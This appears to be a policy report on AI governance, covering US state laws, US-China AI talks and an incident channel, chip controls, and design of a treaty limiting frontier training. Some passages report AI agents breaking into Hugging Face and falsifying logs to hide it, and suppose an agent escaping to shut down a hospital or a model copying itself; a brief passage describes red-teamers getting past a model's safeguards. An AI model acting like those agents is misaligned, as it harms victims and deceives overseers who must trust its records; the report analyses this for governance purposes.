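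California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best evidence that such promises lead to law. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Companies had already written such frameworks, so legislators could require something developers knew how to do. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims, and Illinois has legislated too.

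The opposite case starts from SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to meet conditions before they began training, including the ability to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months after Seoul, and the law California passed a year later asked for much less. On this reading, companies' promises became the upper limit on what legislators would demand. The evidence is circumstantial, because Newsom's stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

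Elsewhere, legislation often came before voluntary commitments. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments, although legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must now assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them or have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market. China required security assessments for many public AI services from August 2023, more than a year before its companies signed their national commitments. Neither government needed voluntary commitments before it could legislate, though companies' frameworks later helped shape the EU's detailed code of practice.

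The United States returned to relying on company promises in September 2026, when Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, with an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to admit outside evaluators, who could observe training as it happens, which the network's testers cannot do. Congress could later make the evaluators' access compulsory, but it could also cite the accord as a reason to wait.

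The laws in force in the EU and California, and New York's forthcoming law, require developers to disclose and manage risks, but not to get permission before a training run. The EU can also act against a model once it exists. SB 1047 came closer to a binding limit on training but never became law.

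## Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI since May 2024. They have agreed that humans should control some military decisions, that officials should meet to discuss risks, and that each side should be able to alert the other to serious AI incidents. Neither has announced a limit on training. The two governments often describe the same agreement differently.

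### From Geneva to the Washington summit

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides announced no agreement, and they did not hold a second round before the Biden administration ended.

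Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words in their written accounts of the meeting. American policy already required human control, so the United States did not have to change its policy, and neither side proposed a way to check compliance.

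Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that they had agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments, confirming earlier remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit omits AI and covers aircraft orders, farm exports and new boards to manage trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says the trade board appears to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room".

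The first session of the AI dialogue took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the negotiations and the dialogue, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi then visited Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House saying that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits related to SI" and meet again by November. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

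The Chinese government confirmed the dialogue and the channel in its list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). It did not confirm the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments' disagreement over the United Nations is more important. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance but wanted the UN to have the central role. Trump soon afterwards rejected global regulation altogether.

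### Testing practices and military decisions

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the closest the talks have come to joint testing, but governments can exchange written methods without testing a model together or letting each other see one. Neither government's account of the leaders' next meeting reports that the exchange Bessent expected took place.

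Trump and Xi held that meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. A commander who ordered an attack and then let drones choose their own targets would comply with the last version but probably not with the first.

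Beijing's account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. The new understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 pledge, which was limited to nuclear weapons. But both governments put the 2024 pledge in writing, while the terms of the new understanding come from one minister's interview.

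Neither government has said how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult because a human-approved attack looks the same from outside as one started by a machine. Human approval can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He also said that China's military has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. The United States is expanding its own military use of AI. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

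### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes and shuts down an American hospital. American officials would see an attack from China and might retaliate before learning that nobody had ordered it. A quick message from Beijing could explain what happened and help the hospital stop the agent.

Beijing could send that message only if the company had told Chinese officials about the escape. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires such reports, but no general federal law does. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. That rule should cover an AI-driven attack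 on a network, but may not cover a model that behaves dangerously inside a laboratory.

A legal duty also has no effect until the company notices the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, the US government could have sincerely denied any American involvement during that week.

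Both governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Before the September summit, they discussed alerts about incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). But they have published no definition of such incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

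Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The choice between these triggers makes a large difference to which incidents would qualify.

| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) |
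|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, an American company | Report | Probably no report |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | No report | Probably no report |
| A Chinese agent accidentally shuts down an American hospital (hypothetical) | Report | Report |
| A model copies itself inside a Chinese laboratory but does not get out (hypothetical) | No report | No report |

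Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings but many more messages, most of them about minor intrusions. Neither trigger covers the laboratory case, though warnings about it might be the most useful to a government worried about losing control of AI. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, lists accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research, along with deliberate attacks that use AI, among the incidents the channel might cover. Reporting research accidents would reveal more about what a country's developers are working on.

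Someone also has to send and receive the messages. Triolo expects each government to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. So far the governments have named only Bessent and He, whose main job in these talks is trade. Sisson thinks both presidents should hear quickly about an incident that affected the control of nuclear weapons, so the staff would also need authority to bypass their superiors. The two militaries have their own working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2–3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Its officers could pass on a warning, but they may be the last to hear about an accident at a private company.

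Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A detailed report could reveal what an unreleased model can do or which defences it got past. The governments could limit a first message to the time of the incident, the systems at risk and the technical signs that help a victim find the agent, and leave out how the model works. They have not published any such rules.

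None of this would prove that a message was true. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, since that excuse is easy to make. Technical records could support an honest explanation, but they can also mislead. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Either side can also refuse to answer. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular low-level messages and practice drills would help build that habit. But the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so a dispute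 over tariffs or chips could interrupt it when the two governments most need to talk.

By late November the channel had both presidents' approval, two senior officials in charge of the wider dialogue, and some domestic reporting rules to build on. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remain unclear. The 1963 US-Soviet hotline was simpler to set up because it required only a reliable line between the two leaders, not an agreed list of events to report.

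### Limits on training and the dispute over chips

In Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he added that his government would not allow it. He also called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that governments must watch.

Trump sounded more flexible about a deal with China alone. Frudd reports that he told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also spoke of joint guardrails. These statements are compatible if he objects to international institutions but would accept a few rules negotiated with Beijing. A halt to frontier training would not meet his condition, because it would threaten the value of the companies he wants to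 protect. He might accept a limit high enough to leave current projects alone, but he has not proposed one. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and called American laboratories' position at the frontier the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Beijing's position on training is harder to establish. In its statements after the three summits of 2026, it neither offered to slow development nor explicitly refused. Guo said in May that the two countries should promote both the development and the governance of AI, which suggests that Beijing does not want governance to hold development back. China is behind and has less compute, so it also has an obvious reason to refuse a cap that would preserve the gap, though a cap that stopped only the leading country's next advance would suit it well.

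The limits Washington does support are on China's access to chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rules could block the method that, according to the White House, a Chinese company used to train Kimi K3 in Thailand. Bessent said that the H200, an Nvidia chip he described as second-tier, was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence.

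China's foreign ministry called the new rules a typical case of economic coercion, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. China's strongest countermeasure is probably its near-monopoly on rare earths and other minerals that technology companies need. CNN cites an estimate that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States are still about 75% below their level before Beijing restricted them, despite a trade deal.

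Both governments kept their dispute over chip exports out of the safety talks. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI risks and did not mention chips. Bessent likewise said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. This lets officials discuss accidents while their colleagues argue over exports. But a limit on training would require counting chips and the computation they perform, so negotiators could not keep the subjects apart for long.

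The chip rules could help or hinder such a limit. They slow a rival's progress, which in Gan's model gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout, and Washington could offer to relax them in negotiations. But Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. If they succeed, American suppliers will have less to withhold, and foreign inspectors will have fewer sales records from which to count China's chips. Bessent thinks the Chinese are many years behind, so Washington may still have time to trade access to chips for restraint, though neither government has said it wants such a trade.

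### A first stage or a ceiling

The two governments have agreed to talk and have made narrow pledges, but they have accepted no limit on training. This record is consistent with the early years of a staged agreement, such as the MIRI scenario, but also with meetings and declarations being the most that two rivals could ever agree on.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. In his view, cooperation is difficult because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic short-term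 goal is a conversation about risk, including what each country can do within its own system. This is close to Sheehan's parallel approach and does not require a later treaty.

Others see more room for growth. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tensions rise. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to settle every dispute. None of the three predicts that the channel will lead to a limit on training, though a channel can be worth having even if it leads to no further agreement.

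There is little sign so far that each step caused the next. After the 2024 nuclear statement, a year and a half passed before the leaders agreed on a new official dialogue, under a different American president and with trade officials in charge. The agreement on an incident channel came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack may have persuaded officials more than the earlier talks did. Unofficial meetings provided some continuity. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has run a dialogue on AI with Brookings since October 2019, so some experts on both sides already knew each other when official talks resumed.

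The absence of a training limit is weak evidence about which explanation is right, because such a limit would probably take years even if the talks were going well. As an example with invented figures, suppose an observer initially considers growth and a ceiling equally likely. If the record so far had a 90% chance of occurring under growth and a 98% chance under a ceiling, the observer should lower the probability of growth from 50% to 48%.

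Steps that demand more of the two governments would be more informative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they will start notifying each other of large training runs by the end of 2027 if cooperation is growing, and a 5% chance if it has reached its ceiling. The observer's estimate of the chance that cooperation is growing would then rise from 48% to 85% if they did so, but fall only to 40% if they did not.

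If either country notified the other of its training runs, that would be a strong sign that cooperation is growing, because such notice reveals something about a country's position in the race. An agreement to discuss how to count chips would also be a strong sign, as would joint tests of a device that confirms how much computation a data centre has used. A published threshold for incidents, with named staff and a first real report, would show that the channel works, but it would be weaker evidence that a training limit might follow. More summits and broader declarations would fit either explanation.

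Whether the talks survive a serious quarrel would also be informative. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Beijing has threatened to retaliate over the chip rules. The Democrats won the November midterm elections and take control of Congress in January, and many of them want tighter export controls. If the AI dialogue continues after the truce collapses, it will have become more than a courtesy attached to trade negotiations, while if it stops, officials will have learned that neither side values it enough to protect it.

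Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Han Lin, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told CNN it was the last chance for American companies to have requests put to Beijing before political conditions change. For AI, the most useful result would be the missing rules for the incident channel, which officials could draft without settling the dispute over chips.

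## Design features that help a limit on frontier training last

If the United States and China ever accept a limit on frontier training, its clauses will affect how long it lasts. Since 2002, three nuclear arms treaties have ended without a replacement, and North Korea has announced its exit from a fourth. In each case, a clause or the lack of one made it easier for the treaty to end or for a state to leave.

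### How arms limits have ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June. Finke quotes his public explanation that the treaty hindered work on defences against terrorists and rogue states. The clause let the departing government judge for itself whether events were extraordinary. If a compute limit used the same wording, a government could give notice as soon as it believed that another country was catching up.

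The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar withdrawal clause, which requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The treaty left unclear whether a state could resume an old notice and what a departing state must do with its nuclear plants. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

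In 1987 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban was permanent, but the treaty provided for only thirteen years of inspections, which ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Scher and colleagues report that Russia stopped observing the limits in 2025. Continuing the inspections might not have caught the missile, since they covered declared sites, but it would have given the two sides some evidence to discuss besides accusations. China, which had many missiles of this kind, was never a party.

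New START ended on schedule. From 2011 it capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reports that it expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. He then called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" in a post reproduced in Geo News' *Trump REJECTS Putin's proposal, calls for fresh nuclear framework* (2026). His officials wanted to include China, which refused because its arsenal is much smaller.

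New START needed a fallback that kept its caps in force while governments negotiated a successor. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were holding no talks on the subject. The Russian state outlet Sputnik has since reported that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but that is not a limit (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

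New START's caps survived the loss of its inspections, which stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, said both countries had stayed within the caps and that American intelligence could check Russia's compliance on its own. A compute limit would be less likely to survive without inspectors, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot detect what its chips are doing.

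### Verification that leaves time to respond

In three of these four cases, the United States ended the restraint openly, by leaving or declining to extend it. Verification cannot prevent an open exit, but it can deal with secret violations if inspectors find them while the other side still has time to act.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. The MIRI draft gives each government 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and submit a register with serial numbers. The government must update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before it moves any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify that they have been destroyed. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. New chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced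 processors and two or three firms dominate the special memory they need. But China's own chip industry is growing, and foreign inspectors would need access to its factories too.

Inspectors then have to confirm that the chips stay at the locations listed in the register. They can live on site, seal equipment and install cameras, as the IAEA does with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

Checking what the chips do is harder. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables between chips. They could also measure electricity use, or rerun a sample of the owner's declared work to see whether the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off.

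| Task | State of the methods |
|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Feasible now for sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, uncertain at 1,000, difficult below 100 |
| Tracking new chips | Feasible now where factories admit inspectors |
| Watching a declared data centre | Feasible now with inspectors, cameras and seals |
| Telling training from ordinary use | Crude methods exist, but reliable and private ones need more research |
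| Monitoring chips remotely with built-in devices | Two to five years of development, then one to four years to refit or replace chips |

These judgements date from late 2025 and come mainly from Scher and colleagues, who want a halt. They also mention less secure devices that engineers could build within months. These might be good enough against a company, but a government would put far more effort into defeating them.

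Larger sites need more frequent inspections. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would take two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, 100 would take about four months, and 1,000 would take less than two weeks. A yearly visit would therefore miss most illegal runs at larger hidden sites. One such run would not give a country a decisive lead, but a series of them might.

After a violation is detected, a country still needs time to confirm it and restart its own training. Suppose a rival could pull ahead in 180 days, and inspectors discover missing chips only at the next quarterly count, up to 90 days after the theft. The accused government then has five days to explain and one more day to open a suspected site. If the other country needs two months to restart training, it finishes after about 156 days, just in time, but three months would be too late. Negotiators could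 shorten any of these steps, and keeping an idle training team ready might be cheaper than doubling the number of inspectors.

The draft's inspection procedure is seriously flawed because a surprise inspection of a suspected site requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state has no right to refuse a surprise inspection, though no government has ever requested one.

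Governments can build much of the verification system before any limit exists. They can register chips at home, and engineers can try to defeat trial verification devices in a test data centre. The two governments would still need an agreement before either could check the other's chip register, but that agreement would not have to restrict training.

### Checking a ban on research

A treaty that also restricts research into better algorithms needs other kinds of evidence of compliance. Aaron Scher, lead author of the MIRI draft, lists 28 possible mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Eight are meant to expose or deter secret projects, for example by rewarding whistleblowers and offering their families asylum. Twelve apply to AI companies and other organisations that have declared themselves, and include resident auditors and automated code reviews. Five check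 how known chips are used, and three try to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because small ones are enough for much of the research. About half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep the equivalent of 16 unmonitored. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a secret team would eventually want a bigger cluster. If inspectors reviewed the code of every large training run at declared sites, the team could not use a method it had discovered there without exposing it. The review would not stop a government that had also hidden a large cluster.

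Automating AI research would make secret projects harder to find. Today such a project needs skilled people, any of whom might talk. Once AI systems can do most of the research, it will mainly need chips. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are among the most promising mechanisms in the catalogue, but whistleblowers, at least, would become less useful just as research sped up.

Governments could set up whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements by employees without new technology, but automated checks on chips need much more work. Scher ranks the mechanisms by informal judgement, without trials, and warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression. He guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this figure speculative. More of the research would probably continue if a government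 ran the forbidden project itself, since its researchers would have little to fear from the law.

Whistleblower protection and intelligence work can begin before a limit is in place, since both also help address theft and accidents. Governments cannot usefully check compliance with a research ban until they have decided which research it covers, and the catalogue does not specify this.

### Who must join before the limit applies

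No government wants to stop training while its main rival is still deciding whether to ratify. A treaty can avoid this by taking effect only when certain countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead names the states that must ratify, and a few of them have kept it out of force for three decades.

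A compute limit could require participation by the United States, China and enough other countries to cover, say, 90% of the world's AI chips. With a threshold based on chip share, the treaty would not depend on any country with few chips. The MIRI draft sets no minimum, although its plan would not work without the United States and China. Taiwan poses a special problem because it makes most of the chips and Beijing would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice, under which Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

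A minimum-party rule has no effect until it is part of a treaty, but governments can count chips in advance. Without that count, they would argue over whether states holding 90% of the chips had joined. They should also keep the wait before the limit takes effect short, or AI companies could rush through large training runs, as weapons designers did with large nuclear tests before the threshold agreed in 1974 took effect.

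Negotiators might also let the obligations lapse if membership later fell below the minimum. This would reassure a government that feared being the last to comply, but the withdrawal of one important member would then end the limit for everyone.

### Thresholds that can move

Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 within two years to keep covering the same models. In a little over four years it would reach 10^22, the level at which monitoring now begins under their draft. A ban on research is meant to slow this decline but would probably not stop it.

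The rule on small clusters would also have to change. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the original threshold, but only about 80 days to reach one nine times lower. The parties would then have to monitor smaller clusters, which are the hardest for inspectors to find and the ones private citizens are most likely to own.

The draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days, after which the United States or China can veto it. This is quick in an emergency, but every lasting reduction depends on two governments that may both want to train larger models. The Montreal Protocol let a qualified majority tighten its limits for everyone, but that would be hard to copy in a treaty that needs both superpowers.

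Negotiators could instead make tightening the default. The threshold would fall by a fixed factor each year unless both governments agreed to hold it, so neither could stop the tightening alone. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the schedule would be too strict, and the treaty would prohibit harmless models and lose support.

Before a limit exists, testing institutes could agree on how to measure algorithmic progress, for example by training small models each year and recording how much computation they need to reach the same score. Under the draft, the technical body would later also measure this progress by testing models trained legally with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Joint testing suits this work because nobody has to decide in advance what score makes a model dangerous.

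### Benefits that stop on violation

Under the MIRI draft, only members could own and trade AI chips, and only under supervision. If a member broke the rules, the council could restrict its AI work further, demand that it give up hardware, and call for sanctions.

The speed of such a penalty depends on what the violator loses. A supplier can cut off rented computing power the same day, but chips already delivered keep working for several years, and the machines that make chips last longer still. The draft therefore approves chip sales between members by default, but requires the council's consensus for sales of chipmaking equipment. It also allows a ceiling on yearly chip production, because a country that received many chips as a reward for joining could train with them after it left. Supplying only rented computing power would avoid most of this risk, but recipients would notice how dependent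 they had become.

These penalties are much weaker against the two leading countries, the United States and China. The draft requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, but nobody could make either country do so without risking war. As technical alternatives, Scher and colleagues mention giving each country a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or making new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Licences are safer because a government that wrongly suspected cheating could renew them later, while a destroyed data centre takes months or years to replace. But hackers might use either mechanism to shut down a country's computers, and a military that relied on AI would be unlikely to accept that risk.

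Suppliers can attach conditions to exports before any treaty exists. Chips that need a licence to run would take years to develop, and replacing the existing stock would take longer, so a government that wants a future agreement to include such chips has reason to start early.

### Escape clauses

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), by Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, models escape clauses, which let a government suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. In their model, governments sign a trade agreement without knowing how strongly domestic industries will later press for protection. A rigid agreement breaks down when the pressure becomes too great. An escape clause prevents this if using it carries a penalty, because governments then use it only when they have to.

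The penalty for using an escape clause has to be large enough that governments don't use it every year, but smaller than the loss from leaving the treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 2 by keeping a limit in an ordinary year, 10 by keeping it in a crisis, and 8 by leaving the treaty. If the penalty is 5, the government complies in ordinary years and uses the clause in a crisis. If the penalty is 1, it uses the clause every year, and if the penalty is 9, it leaves the treaty when a crisis comes.

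The idea works poorly for limits on training. A government that raises a tariff for two years can lower it again and leave its partners roughly where they were, but one that suspends a compute limit for two years keeps the models it has trained. The resulting lead might be permanent, so no ordinary penalty would deter a state that expected it to be decisive.

An escape clause for AI would have to permit something narrower, such as one inspected training run to repair software during a wave of cyberattacks. The MIRI draft has a roughly similar provision, which lets its technical body authorise runs above the threshold if they are for safety tests, medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless a council member objects. Requiring permission in advance protects rivals more than penalising a run afterwards, but a rival could refuse permission in a real emergency. Without a suitable clause,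 a state may suspend its obligations anyway, as Russia did when it stopped inspections under New START, which had no provision for suspension.

An escape clause can't be used until a limit applies, but officials could agree beforehand on which emergencies would qualify, perhaps through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing are setting up. They could also practise handling a request to use the clause.

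### How much notice before leaving

Finke bases his four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. The members should be able to resume training before that country overtakes them. Four months is the record for building a frontier data centre, though the fastest planned site of a gigawatt or more would take 12 months. The notice period would have to be shorter if construction became quicker or the limit fell so low that a small building was enough. It could be longer if members could see or block an outsider's chip purchases.

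Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. He cites the disputes over the anti-missile and non-proliferation treaties as a reason. Even without the clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider approaching the frontier could be such a change.

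In his scenario, the danger is an outsider and the members need to react. If the danger is another member, the notice period gives the others warning, so a longer one is better. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, during which inspectors would watch the departing state surrender its chips. A government that had to give only four months' notice could legally spend them hiring researchers and preparing its data centres, then begin training as soon as the notice expired. A good clause would keep inspectors in place until then and freeze new construction. Given North Korea's example, it should also require a state that cancels its notice to serve the full period if it later decides to leave.

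Notice periods for withdrawal are easy to draft in advance, but they have no effect until states have joined. Monitoring of non-member states, which would justify a longer notice period, can begin at any time.

### When to loosen the limit

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by four criteria, which he ranks. The first is accuracy, meaning that the parties loosen the limit only when AI development has become safe enough, even if companies try to manipulate the result. The second is sovereignty, meaning that governments feel able to sign and are not driven to cheat. The third is verifiability, meaning that everyone can check that the parties have met the condition. The fourth is precedent, meaning that the condition has worked in earlier treaties. His ratings of seven candidate conditions are his own judgements.

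| Possible condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit stays unless all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A single state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global project takes over AI development | Medium | High | Low | Low |
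| Enough progress in safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Several ratings seem generous. Finke gives a period without incidents a high mark for verifiability, yet notes that investigators may be unable to tell whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also stage incidents. A record of safe use under the limit would reveal little about the larger models that developers would train after it ended.

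Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for loosening the limit, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards on ten harmful requests. None succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened the limit because of a defence that soon failed.

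He therefore recommends a fixed five-year term, with a new organisation to work out the conditions. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member states would also have to accept them, since some would worry about AI more than the experts did and others less. If the states could not agree within five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

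The plan reverses the order of the ozone model, since the limit would come first and the parties would work out later how to lift it. Finke gives the speed of AI development as the reason. The plan is weakest when the five years end. If extension requires agreement, a government that wants to resume training can refuse and wait for the limit to expire, as New START did. Companies would know the date in advance and could stockpile chips and lobby against renewal. A limit that continued until the parties agreed on conditions for lifting it would avoid these problems, but fewer governments would sign it.

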